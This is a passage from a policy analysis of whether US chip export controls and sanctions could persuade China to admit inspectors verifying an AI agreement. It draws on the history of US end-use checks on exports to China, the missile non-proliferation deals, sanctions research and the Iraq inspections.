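| End-use checks, 2022 | Blacklisting of particular companies | Visits resumed | More than 130 in about a year |

### Computers that sold without inspections

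In the 1990s, American officials worried that exported high-performance computers could help design submarines or simulate nuclear explosions. They rated the machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and monitored sales of those above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, Russia and India. China had almost no high-performance computer industry of its own. If dependence on American technology were enough to make China accept inspectors, the United States should have been able to secure inspections then.

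Washington had been trying since the early 1980s to verify how China used American technology, and China had refused on grounds of sovereignty. *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of the House Select Committee's Cox Report, says the refusals had "little consequence" because Washington kept approving sales. In 1996 it let civilian buyers in China import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. American companies sold China 23 computers in this range that year and 123 the next.

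This is what the leverage view predicts, but it doesn't show that withholding the computers would have changed China's mind, because Washington didn't try.

One case from this period shows that China's government could identify the real buyer of an American computer when it chose to. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer that went to Changsha, to what the reseller called an educational institute. When the American embassy asked about the institute, China's trade ministry (MOFTEC) denied that it had military ties. The ministry later told the embassy that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company reportedly belonging to China's defence-technology commission. The ministry said the government would not help to recover the computer, but the computer was back in the United States by November 1997.

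The same month, Congress passed a law requiring the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to about fifty countries of concern. The law placed no obligation on China, set no deadline for the checks, and let exporters keep shipping to countries that refused them. Over the following year or so, American agencies let 442 of 503 proposed computer sales to China go ahead without a licence, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

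China agreed to an arrangement on checks in June 1998, while President Clinton was visiting the country. Its terms, as the select committee described them, gave China control at every step:

- American requests for a check were not binding.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check.
- American embassy staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
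- China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived.

The committee called these terms "wholly inadequate". A Commerce Department official described slightly better terms to the committee, under which the ministry ran the checks with the American commercial attaché present. The committee could not publish more of the agreement because the Clinton administration said China would object.

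The first results were poor. GAO reported that the Commerce Department had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported to countries of concern in the law's first year. Nearly two-thirds of the unchecked computers were in China, where the department had checked 1 of 191, compared with 21 of 33 in Russia and 20 of 29 in India.

China's refusals only partly explain why 190 computers there went unchecked. China would not let officials visit 105 of them, which had arrived before the arrangement began. Another 82 arrived afterwards without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required, and requests to check the remaining three were pending. Washington did not require American exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999, so it had failed to meet the conditions for its own checks. China had also done little to prepare, since the office that issued the certificates reportedly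 had a staff of five.

### What a visit could find out

A visit confirmed where a computer was but not how it was being used. The Commerce Department told its officials to record the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who could use the machine remotely and notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. In another country, one such visit found two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. But the officials had no special computer training, and experts at the American nuclear weapons laboratories said it was easy to hide how a computer was being used.

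Johnson (2000) told the Senate on behalf of GAO, in *Export Controls*, that inspectors could learn more by examining a computer's internal data, but that this would be costly and intrusive and would need experts. Some American licences already let officials or exporters inspect computer logs, visit at short notice or monitor a machine electronically. But the Commerce Department told GAO that it no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and was not monitoring any computer remotely, in China or elsewhere. It left most of this work to the exporters.

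Washington also relaxed export controls that it might have traded for Chinese cooperation. By February 2000 it had raised the speed above which computers sold to civilian buyers in China needed an export license from 7,000 to 20,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). It did so because it thought the faster machines had become too widely available to control, not because China had cooperated. Washington could lose bargaining power over AI chips in the same way if it eases controls in response to the market and asks for inspections separately.

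### The 2004 understanding

Checks became more common after the certificates were in place. International Information Programs, a State Department office, later reported 42 checks in China over 12 months. But the Commerce Department could not keep up, and by 2002 about 700 checks in China were outstanding. That year the department named 11 foreign companies it had been unable to check, nine of them in China, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce Department Advises Exporters of Verified End Users*. This list was an early form of the Unverified List, which warns exporters about particular buyers.

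The two governments reached a broader understanding in April 2004 that set procedures for visits, increased the number China would allow and created a way to settle disputes. The text is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with the 1998 terms. The American government's summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), presented the understanding as a trade in which better checks would allow more high-technology exports to China.

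That October, Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, said the United States could be more flexible in granting licences only where countries allowed checks. In *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), he reported that American teams were now making their visits without "any resistance" and had found no diversions.

China may have wanted more than licences. The understanding was part of a wider trade package in which China also agreed to drop a national encryption standard for wireless devices and to act against piracy. A week later, the Bush administration rejected a complaint about China's labour practices and said it would not accept an expected petition about China's currency. *Commerce Closes Door for Now on China's Market Economy Status*, an article in the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, described this as a return for China's concessions, including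 the one on visits. It is therefore hard to tell how much the promise of technology contributed to China's cooperation.

Juster's account was also too optimistic about what would follow. In April 2006 the two governments were still calling for "full implementation" of the understanding, according to BIS's *United States-China High Technology and Strategic Trade Cooperation* (2006). GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that checks on chipmaking equipment and materials in China remained limited. BIS had approved 1,466 licences for such goods between 2002 and 2007, and 903 of them required a check after delivery. BIS would not let GAO publish how many checks BIS had made.

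GAO (2004) found that between 2000 and 2002 the Commerce Department checked only about 6% of the licences it granted for countries of concern, so the small number of checks in China does not necessarily mean that China was refusing them.

### Auditing the trusted buyers

The nearest precedent for inspecting a Chinese chip factory is a programme to make trade easier. In June 2007 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to let "validated end-users", Chinese companies it had screened, import certain controlled goods without a licence for each purchase. In return, the companies had to keep records and accept on-site reviews by American officials. BIS approved the first five that October. Three of them, including SMIC, which now makes Huawei's AI chips, could import chipmaking equipment.

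The reviews could have gone further than an ordinary end-use check. BIS could limit the kinds of chips a company made with the imported equipment and require it to screen its customers. To enforce such terms, officials might have to look at a factory's production and sales as well as its machines.

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) objected within weeks. That October, it forbade Chinese organisations to host foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. It also asked BIS not to approve any more trusted buyers until the two governments had agreed on terms for the reviews. The companies had already agreed to the reviews, but the ministry did not accept this as China's agreement. Buyers of the H200 could run into the same problem.

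In March 2008 a senior ministry official told GAO that reviews could still take place under the 2004 understanding or a new agreement. Using the 2004 understanding would have brought back some of the paperwork the programme was meant to remove, because it required a Chinese government statement for each shipment. That September GAO recommended suspending the programme until there was an agreement, but BIS disagreed.

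A few months later, BIS threatened to do that. The ministry then signed a deal at midnight on 12 January 2009, eight days before President Bush left office. The deal let American officials audit the trusted buyers' compliance records and interview their employees. The older arrangement allowed only physical checks on the goods, according to WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009). The new checks applied to Chinese chip factories and were more intrusive than those China had accepted before.

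How much China stood to lose is unclear. A BIS source told WTTL that the five approved companies and five more awaiting approval would account for about 90% of licensable American exports to China. BIS had earlier given GAO a figure of 40%. But the companies had hardly used the programme. Between the first approvals and June 2008, about 6% of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China went through it, and the rest went under ordinary licences. If BIS had suspended the programme, the companies could have gone back to those licences.

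China therefore accepted closer checks to keep a programme that was convenient and might become valuable later, not to save its chip industry. The immediate reward was also modest. BIS (2009) announced "full implementation" of the programme, but it approved only one more Chinese company that April, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. The council still credits China's agreement with reviving the programme, which had nearly collapsed.

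The deal covered American equipment and related records. It did not give officials the right to count everything a factory made or to examine machines from Chinese suppliers, and an inspector looking for undeclared AI chips would need both rights.

### Promises about missiles

To curb China's missile exports, Washington imposed sanctions first and then offered to lift them. This is closer to what the leverage view proposes for chips than the cases above, in which Washington mostly bargained with access that Chinese buyers already had.

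In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked exports of satellites, missile technology and fast computers. In February 1992 China promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of countries that limits missile exports, and Washington lifted the sanctions the next month.

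The two sides soon disagreed about what China had promised. The regime's main limit applies to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China's M-11 had an advertised range of about 280 kilometres with a heavier warhead, so Chinese officials could argue that it fell below the limit. American officials replied that it could exceed 300 kilometres with a lighter one. The United States concluded that China had sent M-11 technology to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions in August 1993, which again held up satellite exports.

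In October 1994 China made its second promise, agreeing not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 kilometres. This settled the argument about warheads, and Washington lifted the sanctions in November. But the promise covered complete missiles and barely addressed parts and know-how, so later disputes were about those.

China made its third promise in November 2000, when it said it would not help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and that it would publish a list of missile-related goods needing an export licence. The United States waived sanctions over past Chinese sales to Pakistan and Iran and agreed to resume processing licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. By September 2001 Washington had sanctioned another Chinese company over sales to Pakistan and stopped the satellite licences again.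 China published its list of controlled goods in August 2002.

In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia, traces these changes and argues that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting influence on China. Sanctions and rewards were only part of that influence. Chinese officials gradually came to see the spread of weapons as a danger to China too, wanted better relations with Washington, and built up the expertise and laws to control exports. Progress was slowest on missiles. China had not helped write the regime's rules, and it linked its restraint to American arms sales to Taiwan. President Bush had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992, months after China's first promise.

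Medeiros judges China's compliance mixed. China sold fewer complete missiles and helped fewer countries, but it continued to trade in parts and technology. The reductions were a real achievement for American policy and took more than a decade of renewed sanctions and new promises.

The missile deals are a weak precedent for compute verification because none let American officials visit a factory or inspect a shipment. Washington had to rely on intelligence to judge whether China was keeping its word. Lifting sanctions got China to limit its behaviour and eventually to pass laws, but not to admit inspectors. An AI agreement based on similar promises would be much weaker than one with inspections, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile sale.

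### The October 2022 threat

End-use checks in China had stopped again by 2022. Kurland (2024) told the Senate in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* that by then the Chinese government had not allowed one in over two years. On 7 October 2022, the day it issued its first broad controls on AI chips, BIS responded with a policy that had two deadlines.

Once BIS asks for a check, the foreign government has 60 days to make it possible. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List, which means extra paperwork and the loss of some licence exemptions. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which would cut off most of its American supplies. The policy applies even when the company is willing and its government is to blame, according to WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022). A Chinese ministry that blocks a check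 now puts a Chinese company at risk.

Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* reported that BIS added 31 parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine, all of them in China. The second 60-day period began immediately for companies already on the list.

China responded quickly. By early December Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at MOFCOM, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). On 16 December BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after successful checks. BIS (2022) said it moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List the same day because their government was still preventing checks. China could see the benefit of cooperating and the penalty for refusing. Kurland said BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after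 the policy began.

Kurland worked on the policy's enforcement and had reason to credit it, but the timing supports him. Two other events might explain the 25 removals, but most of the checks behind them must have taken place before either event could have made much difference. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022 and tried to calm relations, and in December China began to lift the pandemic restrictions that had made visits harder.

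This episode fits poorly with the simplest version of the distrust view. The United States had just introduced its most severe technology controls on China, yet China became more willing to let American officials visit its companies. China's distrust did not stop it from accepting limited checks when refusing them carried a clear and immediate penalty.

### What happened to Yangtze Memory

Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory, was the best-known company on the October list. In December, BIS removed 25 others from that list but put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications covering every item BIS controls. BIS appears to have carried out the threat, since the 60 days had run out ten days earlier.

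But the official reason, given in BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), was the risk that the company would divert American goods to Huawei and to Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker, both already on the list. So the case does not show that BIS punished a company for a blocked check. It may instead suggest to China that passing a check would not protect a company that Washington had other reasons to restrict.

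This matters more for a chipmaker than for an ordinary importer. BIS wants to know whether an ordinary importer still has the goods it bought. With a chipmaker, BIS may also object to who its customers are or how advanced its factory has become. A visit can confirm that the goods are still there, but it could strengthen the other objections.

### The checks that didn't happen

China's cooperation after 2022 was incomplete. Kurland said BIS added another 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List in 2023, under the new policy, because China had not scheduled their checks in time. This group is separate from the 31 parties added in October 2022. China was still missing deadlines for some checks while more than 130 others took place.

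The best figures on what followed come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). In the five fiscal years to September 2024, the bureau approved 642 checks on goods already delivered to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Checks in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
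| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The number of checks nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which was almost exactly the policy's first year, and then fell by about a quarter. The audit does not explain the fall, so we can't tell whether China became less cooperative or BIS asked for fewer checks.

The figures for 2020 to 2022 seem to contradict Kurland, who said that China had allowed no checks for over two years. But the auditors counted checks that BIS had approved, whether or not they took place, and did not separate the mainland from Hong Kong, where American officials may have had easier access.

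The auditors blamed BIS, not China, for the problems they found. BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its records for months or years. Officials had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. They had carried out most of the other 76, but staff had yet to rate the result and close the file. The record system could not send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog only from the audit.

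The backlog weakened the threat of consequences for failing a check. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese party on an internal watch list, and in five they had not opened an investigation. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement.

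The checks were also rare. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected about one in every 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong. That rate may worry a careless buyer, but it is far too low to count a country's chips. To verify an AI agreement, Washington would need many more inspectors as well as Chinese consent.

### Threatening what China has, and offering what it lacks

American threats in 2009 and 2022 got China to grant access that the 1997 law had not. Each time, Washington could take away something Chinese companies still had, and China could prevent that by allowing a specific check. The 1998 arrangement had no such condition and produced almost no checks at first, even though China depended on American computers. That dependence seems to have mattered less than whether the next sale required a visit.

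This is good evidence for a narrow form of the leverage view. If Chinese companies came to rely on H200s, Washington could probably get officials in to see some of the chips by threatening to cut off particular buyers. But that threat requires trade, which chip denial removes. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also weaken the threat, because a company with few American chips has less to lose.

The threat of being added to the Entity List works worst on the companies that matter most for an AI agreement. Huawei was already on the list when Washington added SMIC in 2020. By January 2024 the list included nearly 800 Chinese parties, according to Kurland. BIS cannot threaten to add a company that is already listed, so it would have to offer removal instead. No visit in China has led to that kind of relief for a leading chipmaker, even after the 2009 deal on trusted buyers, which included SMIC.

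China agreed to these arrangements even though none of them let Chinese officials inspect anything in the United States, which qualifies the claim that it will accept only reciprocal checks. It has been much more consistent in defending its government's control over who visits and when. In 1998 it insisted that its own ministry run the checks, and in 2007 it stopped companies from admitting American officials without permission. The 2022 policy made the consequences of refusal more serious, but American officials still had to ask and wait up to 60 days, during which a determined cheat could move a lot of chips.

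All the visits concerned goods that the United States had sold or licensed, mostly to companies that said they were civilian. China has never let American officials count what Huawei makes for itself, and nothing in this record suggests that the threat of losing American supplies would persuade it to. For Chinese-made chips, the United States would have to offer relief from existing restrictions, as it did in return for promises about missiles, which it had to check from outside China.

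## What research on sanctions predicts

Research on sanctions suggests that China is unlikely to concede much just to end the chip controls. Threats made before a penalty takes effect, and penalties combined with rewards, are more likely to win concessions. This research covers hundreds of cases, compared with only a handful from China's dealings with Washington. But the findings may not fully apply to China, because most of the targets were weaker and the governments imposing sanctions usually wanted a change of policy rather than inspections.

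### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known dataset on sanctions. The third edition has 174 cases, but the main dispute concerns the second, which covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 of them, about a third, as successes. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more, so a "somewhat successful" result with a "modest contribution" from sanctions qualified.

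Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and agreed that five were successes, which is 4% of all the cases. Pape counts a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no other reason that better explains the change.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
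| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no real concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute or otherwise not a sanction | 6 |
| The evidence cannot settle it | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Some of the dataset's errors are hard to defend. For example, it credits sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions in favour of a show of naval force. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-authored the dataset, defended it, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Drury, 1998) reanalysed the same data and found that most of the supposed causes of success were not statistically significant.

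For chips, the definitions matter even more than the count. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which are used to seek a political concession, from a "strategic embargo", which is used to deny an adversary particular goods to prevent or delay military progress. A strategic embargo comes with no demand, so the target cannot end it by conceding.

The chip controls have mostly been a strategic embargo. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the October 2022 rule aimed to cut China off from high-end chips and to stop it making its own advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China could not have satisfied any of those aims by admitting inspectors, so neither success rate measures whether the controls have worked. The rates become relevant, and discouraging, if Washington starts to offer relief in return for inspections.

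The sanctions studies still don't test the stronger half of the leverage view, which relies on China expecting to lose the AI race. Pape would call this kind of pressure economic warfare, which coerces a state, if at all, by convincing it that it is too weak to achieve its aims. He leaves economic warfare out of his count of sanctions cases.

Pape's reasons for expecting sanctions to fail apply to China. Nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, capable governments find substitutes, and rulers can shift the burden onto others. Beijing has already let its AI companies go short of American chips that Washington was willing to license.

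### Why rivals concede least

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) argues that countries often sanction their rivals but rarely win concessions from them. They are reluctant to sanction their allies, but can win significant concessions when they do. Drezner supports this with statistics and with case studies of Russia's dealings with former Soviet republics and American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation on the Korean peninsula.

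*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models sanctions as a game between two states. A state that expects frequent conflict with its opponent is more willing to impose sanctions, but a target that expects the same is less willing to give in, because a concession now would leave it weaker in later disputes.

Suppose sanctions would do a country 10 units of harm and conceding would do it 6. An ally that expects no further disputes would concede. A rival might expect the concession to do it another 2 units of harm in each of three later disputes. Conceding would then do it 12 units of harm in total, so it would refuse, although the sanctions would hurt it as much as the ally.

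This theory predicts that China will resist a check on its computing power more strongly the more that check would help Washington in later disputes. A location report on an imported H200 chip would help very little, but a factory inspection could reveal which suppliers to restrict next. China's decision to let end-use checks resume in 2022 is consistent with the theory, because that concession barely weakened China.

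Mutual inspections would give China more reason to accept verification, since it would also learn things it could use. But it would still have reason to refuse if it had more to hide than the other side or if the agreement locked in its disadvantage in chips.

Chinese public opinion is consistent with the theory. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,506 people conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were willing to make sacrifices rather than give in during a new trade war. They supported retaliation against new export sanctions even if it harmed China's economy, preferably by restricting rare earth exports. About 73% saw the United States as a national security threat.

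Experiments give better evidence that American restrictions cause some of this hostility. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments found the same effect on support for technology cooperation. People reacted this way partly because they wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* describes another randomised experiment, in which reminders of the technology rivalry or of American sanctions made people more willing to share their data with private companies, probably because of nationalism.

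The Chinese public can resent American pressure and still want trade. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 60% of Chinese respondents favoured global free trade and only 18% wanted less commerce and more self-reliance. The council warns in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that respondents to all such surveys may censor themselves. The public would not decide whether to admit inspectors, so its views matter mainly for *S*, the political damage from letting inspectors in. That damage would be greater if the government appeared to be giving in to sanctions.

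### Why threats can work better than penalties

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start. Most successes should therefore happen at the threat stage, and governments should mainly end up imposing sanctions on the countries least likely to yield.

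Suppose governments threaten 100 countries with sanctions and 30 give in at once. The other 70 are sanctioned, and seven of them eventually concede. Anyone who studied only the sanctions imposed would find a success rate of 10%, although the policy worked in 37 of the 100 cases.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American sanctions. It finds that after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States for trade or security were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. Only insulated, inward-looking governments went ahead, and sanctions generally failed to stop them.

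Nicholas Miller of Brown University uses South Korea and Taiwan as his main examples of dependent states. He says both faced serious threats from their neighbours and had already begun nuclear weapons work, but held off because they did not want to damage their ties with Washington. Hersman and Peters explain in *Nuclear U-Turns* that Taiwan yielded mainly by giving up capabilities, and South Korea mainly by changing its intentions.

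American pressure on Taiwan did not succeed easily, even though Taiwan relied on Washington for its defence. Pape removed the 1976 case from the list of sanctions successes because Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. If a state that dependent broke its promise, a Chinese promise not to conduct secret training runs would need checking too.

China looks more like the governments that sanctions failed to stop. It does not rely on the United States for its defence, it already has a large AI industry, and it can retaliate. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) finds that threats also halted programmes that were already running, but only where the state was dependent on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, which China can hardly do now.

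Miller's argument fits third countries better than China. A Southeast Asian government that has close ties with Washington and wants its first large data centre could well accept monitoring to avoid losing access to chips. That monitoring would cover some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it would not require Beijing's consent.

Countries under sanctions are usually stubborn because they have already refused a demand. This may not apply to China. Washington has had chip controls on China since 2022 but has never offered to lift them in exchange for inspections. China has had no chance to refuse that deal, so the fact that the controls are still in place is weak evidence about whether it would.

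### Combining penalties with rewards

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2020) studies all the states that had worked on nuclear weapons and records the political, military and economic rewards and the economic and military punishments they faced over time. It finds that states were more likely to give up their programmes when other countries, mainly the United States, used both rewards and punishments while military force remained a possibility. New leaders and a state's relationship with Washington also affected whether it gave up its programme.

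The rewards included ways for leaders to save face, according to *Delaying Doomsday*, a review of Mehta's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. The review also points out that Mehta recorded sanctions only as present or absent, so blacklisting a few people counted the same as cutting off an industry. The results therefore don't show whether Washington should offer China H200s, Blackwell chips or chipmaking tools.

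Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, is more pessimistic about pressure. Petrovics analysed more than 8,000 country-year observations from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. The effect depended most on what a policy signalled about the target's security, because a state that felt more threatened had more reason to want nuclear weapons.

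Mehta and Petrovics disagree about the value of threats, but both give Washington a reason to offer China more than an end to pressure. It might offer help with AI safety or a formal role in designing the inspections. Using inspectors from an international body would make it easier for Xi to present the agreement as something other than surrender. It would also help if the agreement made China feel safer, for instance by letting it inspect American data centres.

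The military part of Mehta's argument applies poorly to Chinese AI. The United States could threaten a small state's nuclear plant, but an attack on Chinese data centres would risk war between two nuclear powers. Beijing could also take a threat to attack them as proof that it needed more powerful AI. Mehta's own cases include China, which went on to acquire the bomb.

Rewards and threats also both require the target to believe that it can avoid punishment by cooperating, a condition Miller sets out in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). If China expected the chip controls to continue whatever it did, even very damaging controls would give it little reason to accept inspections.

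### How far China is from the countries in the samples

The 40 claimed successes in Hufbauer and colleagues' dataset include sanctions on Ceylon, Lesotho, El Salvador and Nepal, but none on China. In 34 of the 40, the target lost an estimated 5% of its national income or less. The largest losses were 14% in Iran and 13% in Rhodesia. An embargo on AI chips could seriously damage one industry while barely reducing China's national income, so the share of national income lost, the usual measure of how much sanctions hurt, is a poor guide here.

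The nearest match may be the Arab oil embargo of 1973, in which suppliers withheld a critical commodity from the United States, the world's largest economy. The dataset lists it as a success. Pape counts it as a failure, because the Americans and the Dutch would not change their policies towards Israel and the suppliers gave up. The comparison is encouraging for China, except that oil producers needed to sell their oil, whereas Nvidia can sell many of its best chips elsewhere.

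The demands also differ, because a state that makes the large concession of stopping a nuclear weapons programme can announce it and then decide how much to reveal, while a state that accepts inspections has to keep giving foreigners access. We cannot estimate how much extra resistance that creates from a sample of policy changes, and Pape's five successes out of 115 do not mean there is a 4% chance that China will accept inspectors.

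### States that built the technology themselves

Research on nuclear technology supports the claim that denial eventually stops working. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. Nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Fourteen countries managed it with few people and resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

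Denial still mattered for a time. Kemp, a former State Department adviser, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a real barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have lacked the institutions for it. Kemp accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Controls therefore delay badly organised states the most, a group that does not include China, which already designs and makes AI chips.

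Chips are also harder for a latecomer to master than centrifuges. The technology for making nuclear weapons changed little while countries' skills improved, so latecomers only had to reach a fixed standard. An AI chip that matches last year's best may already be too weak to win a race. Making one requires lithography machines that very few companies can build and that also keep improving. Denial could therefore keep China behind for much longer than it kept states from building centrifuges.

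But the leverage view requires China to want the foreign product as well as face a long delay, and a government making slow progress may still prefer its own product. Kemp concludes instead that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons. For AI, this suggests looking at fear of the other side's progress, as the other-causes view does. Kemp also notes that secret centrifuge programmes are very hard to detect. A state denied foreign technology may likewise end up with a stock that outsiders know less about.

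### What earlier controls did to Chinese innovation

The best evidence that American controls increase Chinese research comes from a rule that took effect in June 2007. BIS had planned to restrict 77 categories of goods with possible military uses but removed 18 before finalizing the rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods from the 18 removed categories.

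After 2007, affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell in value by 89.5% relative to their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The companies increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

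BIS chose the 18 categories after considering their military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them. This non-random selection could bias the results, but that is less of a worry because Liu and colleagues got similar results when they matched companies with similar histories. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a company can file many without being able to make a competitive product.

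*Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms. After being listed, firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms that started with more patents were less affected.

The two results can be reconciled. The 2007 rule made goods harder to buy, which gave companies a reason to develop replacements. The Entity List also cut companies off from research partners, who were harder to replace. Both papers found more innovation among the suppliers of restricted companies or technologies, although Cao and colleagues found only a modest increase. This is consistent with Rhodium Group's argument that Chinese toolmakers gain from denial even when their customers lose.

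Neither paper covers the chip controls of October 2022, and the evidence since then is weaker. Chinese applications for semiconductor patents rose by 42% in a year, from 32,840 to 46,591, while American applications rose by 9%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions*. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the rise the controls caused. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes a major shift towards Chinese-made chips to the controls, but the shift is clearest in older types of chip, which matter less for AI.

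Some broader changes may also make denial less effective. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked 6.7 million Chinese patents to the research behind them and found that China increasingly relies on its own science. American applications for patents in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with other fields, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025). There is little evidence on how the controls affect Chinese companies' finances, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026).

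China can innovate more without becoming less willing to accept inspections. It accepted audits of its trusted buyers in 2009, when its companies were already doing more research. But Huawei already supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, so Beijing has less reason to accept audits of AI chips.

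## When sanctioned states let inspectors in

Few of the sanctions cases that researchers have counted involved inspectors. Five that did were Iraq, Libya, Iran, North Korea and India. Other governments withheld trade or technology from each country and sought to inspect its weapons or nuclear programme, with very different results. The Soviet Union is a useful contrast because it accepted inspectors while under a Western technology embargo that was not part of the bargain.

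### Iraq: a promise that Washington took back

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war. The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 kept the ban and required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. Inspectors had the formal right to go anywhere. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected most of the sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, inspected the nuclear ones.

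In return, the resolution would allow other countries to buy Iraq's oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the weapons demands.

Washington undermined this promise within weeks. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and President Clinton said they would last as long as Saddam did. The United States had a veto in the Council, so Iraq could not sell its oil freely without American agreement.

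Iraq cooperated more when sanctions relief seemed close. It resisted long-term monitoring of its factories for two years, then accepted it in November 1993, hoping to end the oil ban. In October 1998 the UN Security Council offered to review Iraq's compliance but, at American insistence, would not commit to lifting the ban afterwards. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM the next day. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years.

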